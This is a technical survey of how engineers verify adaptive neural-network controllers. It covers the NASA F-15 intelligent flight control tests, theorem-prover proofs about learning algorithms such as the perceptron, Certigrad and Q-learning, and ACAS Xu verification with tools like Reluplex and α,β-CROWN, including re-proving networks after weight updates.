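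In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) notes that the tool can evaluate a network without knowing the correct weights, which is useful for a controller that may have many correct sets of weights or none. He reports a test on the F-15 system with a tail surface stuck at 2 degrees, in which the tool gave a high confidence reading while the control errors were small. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the network was wrong and the tool gave a low confidence reading. An error bar can also be narrow around a bad value if its statistical assumptions are wrong. Larson and colleagues do not list the tool among the monitors that could disengage the network.

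### Flights with a jammed tail surface

In simulations reported by Williams-Hayes (2005) before the flights, the second design met its objectives. The results in the air were mixed.

One simulated failure froze the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail. The two halves move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help roll it. With one half frozen, pulling the stick produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings from 1 to 3 are Level 1, from 4 to 6 Level 2, and from 7 to 9 Level 3. NASA aimed to improve handling by one level after a failure.

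The table gives the ratings for holding a precise position in formation. Both pilots rated the aircraft 2 when nothing had failed.

| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position for steady flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
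| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the neural network. The best case was Pilot A's flight with the stabilator 2 degrees from normal. The network made the aircraft respond faster in pitch and reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt like the undamaged one.

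Pilot B had the opposite experience with the same failure. The network introduced a *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rocking. When Pilot B aimed a gun sight at another aircraft in a 3 g turn, the rating for fine control in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to particular weights. One weight in the pitch network fed rolling motion into the pitch control, which reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the aircraft's response in roll. A weight in the roll network could have cancelled the distortion if it had moved from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. It hardly moved, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to keep the network from learning too much. A smaller one would have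 allowed the correction, but it would also have made the network more sensitive to small errors.

The pilots were also learning, which made it harder to separate the network's contribution from theirs. Pilot A's rating for the first failure in the table improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the network off. The pilot had unknowingly begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which left less for the network to improve. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures.

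### Better stability, but weights that did not settle

The network did better when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. The F-15's canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. The engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, so the canards moved in the opposite direction.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, at a multiplier of −1.5, the measured phase margin was 17.4 degrees without the network and 46.3 degrees with it. With the network, the control loop's gain could have fallen by about 44% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 18% without it. At a multiplier of −0.5, where the phase margin was still comfortable, the network barely changed it.

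These are large improvements, but Bosworth calculated the margins with the network's weights fixed at their average values from the test manoeuvre. In flight, the weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, they changed further and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but the gain kept rising, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule used tracking errors but no measure of stability, so nothing would have slowed the rise until the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth proposed adding the stability margin to the learning rule.

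A later version behaved similarly in a simulator test described by Larson and colleagues, in which four yaw weights grew throughout each run. The engineers accepted the result because the weights were still small when the runs ended.

Some feared problems with learning controllers did not occur. Bomben and colleagues report that sensor noise did not spoil the learning and that the network did no harm when nothing had failed. They also report that the floating limiter did not disengage the network during normal flying, although aggressive flying triggered the limiter a few times.

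### Simulated failures and real damage

All the pilot ratings come from two pilots flying at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The engineers also ruled out testing stabilator failures larger than 4 degrees, because a sudden return to normal control would have jolted the aircraft too violently.

That return to normal control is the main reason the flights could be safe without a proof, but it also means their safety record does not carry over to a damaged airliner. The failures existed only in software, so when the system disengaged, the pilot got back an intact aircraft and a conventional controller designed for it. On an aircraft with a broken tail, disengaging the network would leave the damage in place, and the conventional controller might not be able to fly it safely. Jacklin adds that the military may tolerate some failures of adaptive control in restricted airspace,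 but that they are unacceptable in civil aviation.

The designers also knew which failures they would simulate. Bomben and colleagues say the system needed extensive tuning to perform well across its range of flight conditions, and admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

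## Theorem provers applied to learning algorithms

The F-15 engineers had a proof on paper that their network's weights would stay bounded. A few researchers have gone further and used computers to check claims about learning, some with model checkers and others with interactive theorem provers, which a person guides. Most of the resulting theorems are about a learning algorithm, for example that it eventually stops making mistakes, and fewer are about what a trained network does, such as keeping a car on the road.

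### A network that learns XOR before a deadline

In 2005, three researchers at the University of Kent used a model checker to show that a small neural network would learn its task in time. They were interested in controllers for aircraft and spacecraft, which have to adapt within a short period after something goes wrong. Jacklin pointed out that stability proofs do not guarantee adaptation within a set time.

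The task was XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output neuron, with six connections. The researchers described each neuron as an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. A neuron waited for its inputs, spent 5 time units on its calculation, sent out the result and adjusted its weights. The learning rate was 0.05, the weights started at random values around 0.2, and the deadline was 5,000 time units.

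The network counted as successful when its outputs were on the correct side of 0.5. The researchers wanted to prove that it would succeed before the deadline and stay successful, but their model checker, Uppaal, did not support formulas of that form. They therefore added a test automaton that entered a state called "Fail" if the network was not successful at any point after the deadline. Uppaal showed that no run of the model could reach "Fail", which meant that the network always learned XOR in time and further training never undid it.

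This result is unusual in covering both the learning and the trained network, but it depends on the task being small. XOR has only four possible inputs, so training covers every input the network will receive. A flight controller receives readings that were not in its training data, and nobody can list them in advance.

The number of states also grows too fast for larger networks. If each of the six weights could take 256 values, there would be about 280 trillion combinations. With 100 weights, the number would have more than 240 digits. A model checker explores only the combinations that learning can reach, but even those soon become too many to check. The time units were also arbitrary, so the deadline did not correspond to any number of seconds on a real computer.

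### A limit on the perceptron's mistakes

Theorem provers avoid this problem because they do not visit states one by one. In *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (2017), Murphy, Gray and Stewart used the prover Coq, now called Rocq, to check a classic result about the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957.

A perceptron sorts inputs into two classes. If the weighted sum of the inputs, written w·x, is positive, the class is +1, and if it is negative, the class is −1. It learns only from mistakes. If it misclassifies an example x whose correct label is l, the rule is

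new w = w + l·x

The theorem states that if some set of weights, w\*, classifies every training example correctly, the perceptron rule will make only a limited number of mistakes and then stop, with weights that also classify every example correctly. The rule does not need w\* as an input.

The proof compares two facts about the length of w, written |w|. For simplicity, suppose that all the weights start at zero.

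1. Let a be the smallest value of l(w\*·x) among the training examples. Each correction raises w\*·w by at least a, so after k mistakes w\*·w is at least ak. The product of two lists of numbers cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so |w|² is at least a²k²/|w\*|².
2. A correction changes |w|² by 2l(w·x) + |x|². Because the perceptron made a mistake, l(w·x) is zero or negative. Each correction therefore adds at most M, the largest |x|² in the training data, and after k mistakes |w|² is at most Mk.

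The first quantity grows with k² and the second only with k, so they can both hold only while

k ≤ M|w\*|²/a²

Suppose there are two examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (1, 2) with label −1. The weights (1, −1) give sums of 1 and −1, so they can serve as w\*, with a = 1. The squared length of w\* is 2 and that of each example is 5, so the perceptron can make at most 5 × 2 = 10 mistakes. It makes two. Starting from (0, 0), it gets a sum of 0 for the first example, which counts as a mistake, and the weights become (2, 1). The second example then gives 4 when the sum should be negative, so the weights become (1, −1), which classify both examples correctly.

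The theorem does not cover new inputs. The weights (1, −1) and (3, −2) both classify the two training examples correctly. For the input (4, 5), however, they give sums of −1 and 2, so two perceptrons could both satisfy the theorem and still classify that input differently.

The same argument works when examples arrive during use, provided that one fixed w\* suits them all and that a and M do not change. But it limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen, so a perceptron might make its tenth mistake after years without one. Damage to an aircraft could also change which answers are right, and then no single w\* would suit the examples from both before and after the damage.

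The theorem does not cover XOR, because no single weighted sum can compute it. On such data the perceptron never stops updating its weights. Murphy and colleagues add that networks with several layers and smooth outputs may fail to converge, so their proof does not extend to these networks.

The proof also assumes exact fractions, whereas most software rounds its numbers. On 208 sonar readings of mines and rocks, the verified program needed 275,227 passes through the data and took more than two hours. An ordinary program with rounded numbers took 49 seconds, but its weights misclassified two readings. Murphy and colleagues therefore built a small checker and proved it correct. A fast, unverified program can do the learning, and the checker then confirms or rejects the weights. Checking took 0.3 seconds for the sonar data.

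### Correct gradients

Larger networks learn by gradient descent. A programming error in a gradient may make training go badly, but it is hard to notice because noisy data or a poor design can have the same effect. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad in the theorem prover Lean and proved that its gradients are correct.

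They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ), a smoothed version of ReLU. Suppose a programmer writes its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for every x except 0, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is the correct formula, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the program.

Certigrad's main theorem is about networks that make random choices during training. Each run gives a slightly different gradient, and the theorem is that these gradients average to the true gradient. Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a network on images of handwritten digits, and the network performed about as well as the same one trained with TensorFlow, a standard tool.

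They took many standard facts about gradients and integrals as axioms, and they warn that a single false axiom could make any false statement provable. They also left matrix multiplication to an unverified library. Like the perceptron proof, the theorem is about exact numbers, not the rounded ones the computer uses.

A correct gradient guarantees little about a network's behaviour. The gradient of the neuron that controls a valve was correct, but a large learning rate still moved the neuron's weight out of the safe range.

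*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general theorem about gradients. It represents a network as a graph of elementary operations, such as multiplying matrices or applying ReLU. If the derivative rule for each operation is correct, then backpropagation, the standard method of combining these derivatives, gives the correct gradient for the whole graph. ReLU needs an extra condition because it has no derivative at 0.

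TorchLean can also certify what a trained network does. Engineers often convert a network to another format before verifying it, and the converted version may behave differently. TorchLean avoids this by running, training and verifying the same graph. On 30 benchmark problems about networks that read handwritten digits, the methods checked in Lean certified at most 6, while an outside tool whose results Lean had not checked certified 13. The proof also does not cover fast code for graphics processors.

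The two kinds of theorem in TorchLean do not together guarantee anything about learning. The gradient theorem holds for any weights, but each certificate covers only one set of weights. No theorem establishes that the certificate will still hold after a training step, even if the gradient is correct.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One of the oldest methods, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to situation s′. The program then updates the entry:

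new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α(r + γ · best Q(s′) − Q(s, a))

Here "best Q(s′)" is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α is the step size. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next estimate is 3, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target, from 2 to 2.85.

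In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used Lean to prove that the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1. Zhang also proved a similar result for linear temporal difference learning, which replaces the table with a weighted sum of fixed features and so resembles a single neuron. Neither theorem covers a network with several layers.

The Q-learning theorem has three main conditions:

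- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- The program chooses its actions by a fixed policy, which can lead from any situation and action to any other without settling into a regular cycle.
- The step size shrinks over time, as 1/(t + 2)^ν for step t, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

An adaptive controller would normally break the second condition because it acts on what it has learned. The F-15's controller acted on what it had learned once the engineers connected its network to the controls. Zhang expects proofs about a changing policy to need major changes to the Lean framework.

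The third condition also conflicts with the purpose of adaptation. With ν = 0.75, the first step size is about 0.59, but after a million steps it is about 0.00003. If a rudder jammed then, the program would hardly adjust to it. Unlike the XOR study, the theorem gives no deadline for learning, because it describes the limit as learning continues forever.

These proofs are still useful because it is easy to make mistakes in this field. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper on another reinforcement-learning algorithm whose erratum suggests that a major result was entirely wrong.

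### From a verified network to a safe car

In *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Shafique, Naseer and colleagues called interactive theorem proving "scarcely explored" for deep (multilayer) networks. They explained that it requires detailed knowledge of the system and an expert who understands why a property holds, under what assumptions, and how to prove it. Their only example was the perceptron proof.

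According to George and colleagues, Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, into the prover Isabelle/HOL and proving safety or correctness properties of them. Size remained a problem. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) noted in *Vehicle* that recent proofs in Coq dealt with networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. In a later paper, also called *Vehicle*, they put the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive prover at a few hundred neurons.

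Vehicle is a tool that avoids this limit by dividing the work. A network verifier proves a property of the network, and a theorem prover uses that property to prove something about the whole system. The example in the 2022 paper is a car on a straight road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre line. A crosswind can change by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's position can be wrong by at most 0.25. A network with more than 20,000 nodes receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c(x, y). The verifier, Marabou, proved that

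|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. In this model, the car's next position is

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + c(x, y) + (change in wind)

Replacing the two positions with the sensor readings turns the first three terms into c(x, y) + 2x − y, which has an absolute value below 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1, so the next position is less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25 units of the centre, so the same argument applies at every later step. The researchers checked the full proof in the prover Agda.

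This theorem describes what a trained network does, but it could also be useful for adaptive networks. The proof that the car stays on the road assumes only that the network satisfies the inequality, so the weights could change between steps as long as every version of the network satisfied it. Only the proof about the network would need to be repeated after an update, though Daggitt and colleagues point out that verifying a large network can take hours or days. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network's file so that the proof stays tied to the right version.

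The combined proof is only as reliable as the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) reports that network verifiers can contain bugs and rounding errors that attackers could exploit. One remedy is for the verifier to output evidence for its result, which a much smaller program can check. Researchers have built such a checker for Marabou and proved it correct in Imandra, an industrial prover.

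The successor to the original Vehicle works with four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* to prove the safety of a simulated medical device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network sets the dose from five measurements, including the patient's weight and the drug's current concentration. The proof covers unlimited time, whereas automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period. It also describes the drug's concentration with differential equations, which are more realistic than the separate time steps of the car example. The network's weights are fixed, however, and the theorem prover still accepts the property of the network as an axiom or assumption,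 without checking the verifier's work.

### What cheap proofs change

The labor involved is one explanation for the shortage of such proofs. Zhang's project took three months of part-time work, even with help from AI models. One formula that people would find straightforward needed about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. In November 2025, Zhang judged that AI could not have done the work alone because it was not reliable enough at translating theorems into formal language or designing a framework for the proofs.

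By then, AI had taken over much of the work on one large proof. Zhang describes Gauss, an AI agent from Math Inc. that completed a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number. Gauss started from milestones that people had reached and followed an 83-page plan written by people, who revised it several times in response to the agent's progress and failures.

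As agents take over more of this work, labour becomes a weaker reason to leave a learning algorithm unproved. So does the need for an expert who can construct the proof, the second obstacle that Shafique and colleagues described, although people supplied much of that expertise for Gauss. Agents could write the missing libraries and translate pen-and-paper stability proofs into Lean, which might expose mistakes in the originals.

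If proofs took less time, they could also help engineers find the right assumptions. For example, engineers who tried and failed to prove the valve neuron safe at a learning rate of 0.5 would learn that the proof also needs a limit on the target t. Few teams can work this way when each attempt takes months.

Mathematicians had agreed on what the prime number theorem states long before the agent Gauss began work, but there is no equally precise, agreed statement of what a damaged aircraft must do. An agent can suggest one, but engineers, pilots and regulators still have to decide whether it describes the safety they want.

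Proofs also cannot guarantee that their assumptions will hold, whether these concern future examples or the behaviour of a damaged aircraft. If a network behaves unsafely under the stated assumptions, making proofs easier to produce will only reveal the problem sooner.

The F-15 example suggests that effort was not the only reason theorem provers were seldom used. The engineers already had a stability proof for the aircraft's simple networks, and checking it with a theorem prover would not have given them the size of the bound.

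Writing a new proof after every update is also hard because there is so little time. On the F-15, each proof would have had to be ready within 0.0125 seconds, before the weights changed again. Certifying a whole range of weights in advance is more practical.

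## Collision-avoidance networks: proving fixed weights, and proving again after a change

How long a proof takes depends on the network and the requirement. The best-studied test cases come from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers computed a large table of advice, and researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less memory. The networks' weights are fixed, but researchers have changed them to find out how much of an old proof they can reuse.

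### One property in words and symbols

Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Each network returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

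In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and wrote ten properties to test it on these networks. The third property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with angles in radians:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

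A heading of π, about 3.14, means the two aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. The property covers infinitely many encounters, but it is only a partial requirement, because a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

### Why each ReLU can double the work

If a network only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added the results, a computer could find its largest output quickly, however many inputs were possible. ReLU makes this harder because it outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged when it is positive. When the permitted inputs allow both, a verifier may have to check each case separately.

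Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use an example with two ReLUs:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = max(0, −2a)

Here x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. Can y lie between 0.25 and 0.5?

1. Suppose the first ReLU is off. Then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so the difference is at least 1. This case is impossible.
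2. Suppose the first is on and the second off. Then y is 0, which is too small.
3. Suppose both are on. Then a is at least 1, so −2a is at most −2. The second ReLU cannot be on with a negative input, so this case is impossible too.

No permitted input gives such an output. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the first step ruled out two of those combinations at once. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

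Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a property has a counterexample is NP-complete, even when the network uses only multiplication, addition and ReLU, and the property only sets limits on inputs and outputs. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

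One of these puzzles is 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "a or b or not c". A network can encode the puzzle by using 1 for true and 0 for false. For this condition, a neuron computes max(0, c − a − b), which equals 1 when c is true and both a and b are false, the only way to break the condition, and 0 otherwise. The network needs one such neuron for each condition, plus two for each variable to reject values between 0 and 1.

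VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four of the 13 tools solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

### Branch and bound

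Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by using a method called branch and bound. They first calculate bounds on the output for all permitted inputs together, and divide the problem only if those bounds are too loose.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, illustrate the method with a small network. Their numbers fit the formula

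y = 2·max(0, −x) + max(0, x)

The input x lies between −5 and 3, and y must stay between −2 and 12.

1. **Bound.** The first ReLU returns at most 5 and the second at most 3, so y is at most 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. This is above 12, so the verifier cannot decide yet.
2. **Branch.** The verifier splits the inputs into two ranges, from −5 to −1 and from −1 to 3.
3. **Bound again.** In the first range y lies between 2 and 10, and in the second between 0 and 5. Both results are within the limits, which completes the proof.

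The true maximum is 10, at x = −5. The first bound was too high because it added the largest values of both ReLUs, although no single x produces both. If a bound is still too loose after a split, the verifier splits again. If it finds an input that breaks the requirement, it stops and returns that input.

A verifier can also split a ReLU into its on and off cases, as in the example with two ReLUs. Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five, but image networks have thousands, so their verifiers usually split ReLUs instead.

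Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The leading tools enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines. In Wei and Liu's example, max(0, x) never rises above the line that runs from 0 at x = −5 to 3 at x = 3, and max(0, −x) never rises above the line from 5 to 0 over the same range. Adding the lines in the right proportions gives

y ≤ (45 − 7x)/8

The right-hand side is at most 10, so this bound proves the requirement without any split.

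### From days to seconds

Reluplex used the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, and split ReLUs only when necessary. It could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Ladner and colleagues report that the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

The verification contest VNN-COMP now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu case. The 186 cases cover four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In 2026 three tools settled every case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had also ranked it first, among seven tools. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two researchers built in two months with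 Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The head-on property held for 42 networks and failed for three. Another of the three tools, PyRAT, took 0.82 to 3.29 seconds for each of the 42 proofs, excluding startup time. The three failures may come from a fault in the requirement. Those networks are for aircraft that have had no earlier warning and have the longest time left before they lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" could be good advice.

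The contest also includes much larger networks. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights in each | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| TinyImageNet image recognition | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image recognition | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

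The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive across the permitted inputs. Some of the VGGNet16 cases allow only one pixel to change, which limits how many ReLUs are undecided in this way. The image properties are also narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each covers only small changes to one picture, so a proof for one picture does not cover another.

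Some networks of moderate size remain very hard to verify. Kaulen collected six image networks trained to be provably resistant to small input changes, and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties. The verifier left 2,994 of them undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

### Wrong answers and proofs that another program can check

A verifier is itself a complicated program and can make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winning tool had one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. The scoring discourages guessing, because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

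Rounding causes some of the disagreements. To allow for it, the organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, such a counterexample has no longer been enough to overturn another tool's proof.

Agreement between tools is also weak evidence, because they may all miss the same counterexample. The organisers therefore include problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The winner's only penalty came from these problems.

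Running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but confirming that none exists is harder. Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex, to produce a certificate when it finds that no counterexample exists. The certificate is a tree of the case splits Marabou made, with evidence at the end of each branch that the case is impossible.

For the network with two ReLUs, the tree has three ends. At the end where both ReLUs are on, five equations describe the network, and the certificate lists five multipliers: −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0. A checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, which gives

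b = −2x₁ + 2x₂

where b is the input to the second ReLU. Since x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, b is at most −2. But the ReLU is on, so b cannot be negative. This contradiction rules out the case.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, without searching for the multipliers.

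On ACAS Xu, the verifier produced certificates in almost all cases, which added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than finding the proof. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although its organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

A certificate contains equations built from the network's weights, so it no longer applies when the weights change. The way it divides the problem into cases can still be useful.

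### Reusing a proof after an update

Every ReLU is either on or off, whatever the weights are, so a list of on/off cases that covers all the inputs of one network also covers all the inputs of another network with the same layout. After an update, a verifier can therefore start from the old list and calculate new bounds for each case. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a tool called IVAN in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*.

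Their example has four ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1. The output must never fall below −14, so the verifier has to show that the output plus 14 is at least 0. Its first lower bound for that sum is −7, which is too low, so it splits a ReLU into two cases. After four splits it has five final cases and can prove all of them. It has calculated nine bounds, five for the final cases and four for the larger cases it split.

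The researchers then changed some of the weights. Starting again took nine bounds, but IVAN needed only three:

| Method for the updated network | Bounds calculated | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old final cases | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch, with the most useful splits first | 5 | 2 |
| Start from a shortened version of the old tree | 3 | 0 |

The shortened tree leaves out splits that achieved little. IVAN scores each split by how much it improved the bound in whichever half improved less. The first split in the example scored badly, so IVAN removed it and kept the later splits from only one of its halves. Three final cases remained, and the bounds for the updated network were enough to prove all three.

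If one of those bounds had been too loose, IVAN would have split that case further. A badly chosen tree wastes time, but it cannot make IVAN accept a false property, because every case still needs a valid bound for the new weights.

In the main experiments, the update was quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to make the network smaller and faster. IVAN's geometric mean speedup over an ordinary verifier was 3.8 times on ACAS Xu and 2.4 times on image networks. The largest speedup cut a proof from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. Easy proofs gained little, and some became slightly slower because IVAN has to store and process the tree.

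These gains depend on the weights changing only slightly. Ugare and colleagues also randomly changed every weight in five image networks. With changes of 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

They also proved how small a change must be for the old tree to be sufficient, in the case where only the last layer changes. The size of the change must be at most

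m/(c·s)

where m is the margin in the old proof, s is the largest signal that can enter the last layer, and c measures how strongly the property depends on the outputs. If m is 2, s is 10 and c is 1, the limit is 0.2. A proof that only just succeeded leaves almost no room for change.

IVAN's speedups are measured against baseline verifiers that its developers chose, including a 2019 tool for ACAS Xu. The 3.8-fold speedup may not carry over to PyRAT, because a verifier with tighter bounds makes fewer splits, so there is less work to save.

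### Verification while the network is in use

Quantisation happens once, in a laboratory, but Wei and Liu consider networks that keep changing after release, such as one that predicts where a car will go and adapts to its driver. Proving in advance that every version will be safe may be impossible in practice, so they propose verifying the current version at every time step, before anything uses its output.

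This also makes the individual proofs easier. A system that recognises objects in a video, for example, needs a proof only for pictures close to the current one. But the guarantee lasts only while the inputs and the weights stay within the limits the verifier has just checked.

Wei and Liu found that calculating output ranges could take up to 99.4% of the running time. They save time in three ways:

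- **Keep the old splits.** The verifier divides the inputs as it did at the previous step, and makes a new division only when the bounds become much looser.
- **Use the margin.** If the weights have changed by less than the last full check allowed, the old result still holds and the verifier skips the calculation.
- **Recalculate only what changed.** If an update affects only the last layer, the ranges for all the earlier layers are still correct.

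Together these made verification up to 100 times as fast. Ugare and colleagues point out, however, that the method deals with fairly small networks and changes to the last layer, and that it is incomplete, so it may fail to prove or disprove a property. If the verifier finds a violation, Wei and Liu say the system should stop and repair the network, but they leave the repair to future work. A video system can pause for the repair, but an aircraft in flight needs another controller to take over.

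### Whether proofs can keep up with learning

Proving everything again is already practical for networks that engineers update once a day. If all 186 ACAS Xu cases took the full 116 seconds, the set would take six hours on one machine. At two seconds each, it would take about six minutes.

A controller that learns in flight leaves far less time between updates, only 0.0125 seconds on the F-15. The next table shows how many updates an ACAS Xu network learning at that rate would go through during one proof.

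| Proof | Time | Updates during the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on property, PyRAT's fastest | 0.82 seconds | 66 |
| Head-on property, PyRAT's slowest | 3.29 seconds | 263 |
| A harder ACAS Xu case, α,β-CROWN | 12.9 seconds | 1,032 |
| The contest's time limit | 116 seconds | 9,280 |

A speedup of 3.8 would cut a one-second proof to about 0.26 seconds, which is still long enough for 21 updates. A speedup of 100 would cut it to 0.01 seconds, which is just fast enough. But that was the best speedup Wei and Liu obtained, and a controller would probably need proofs of several properties.

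The F-15's networks were only weighted sums, so a computer could have calculated the limits of their output almost instantly. But the engineers were mainly concerned with how the whole aircraft would respond, which a fast network verifier would not have shown.

If each proof leaves some margin, a verifier can take longer than the time between two updates. For example, a neuron that controls a valve has a weight of 0.8, and its output is safe for any weight up to 1, so the margin is 0.2. If no update moves the weight by more than 0.001, the neuron stays safe for at least 200 updates, or 2.5 seconds at the F-15's update rate.

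The verifier works on a copy of the weights while the network goes on learning, so the margin starts to shrink as soon as the verifier makes the copy. The margin has to last through the proof for that copy and the next proof, so a margin of 2.5 seconds allows up to 1.25 seconds for each. Re-proving can therefore keep up with slow, steady learning, but the margin would run out sooner if damage to the aircraft caused large errors and the weights changed quickly.

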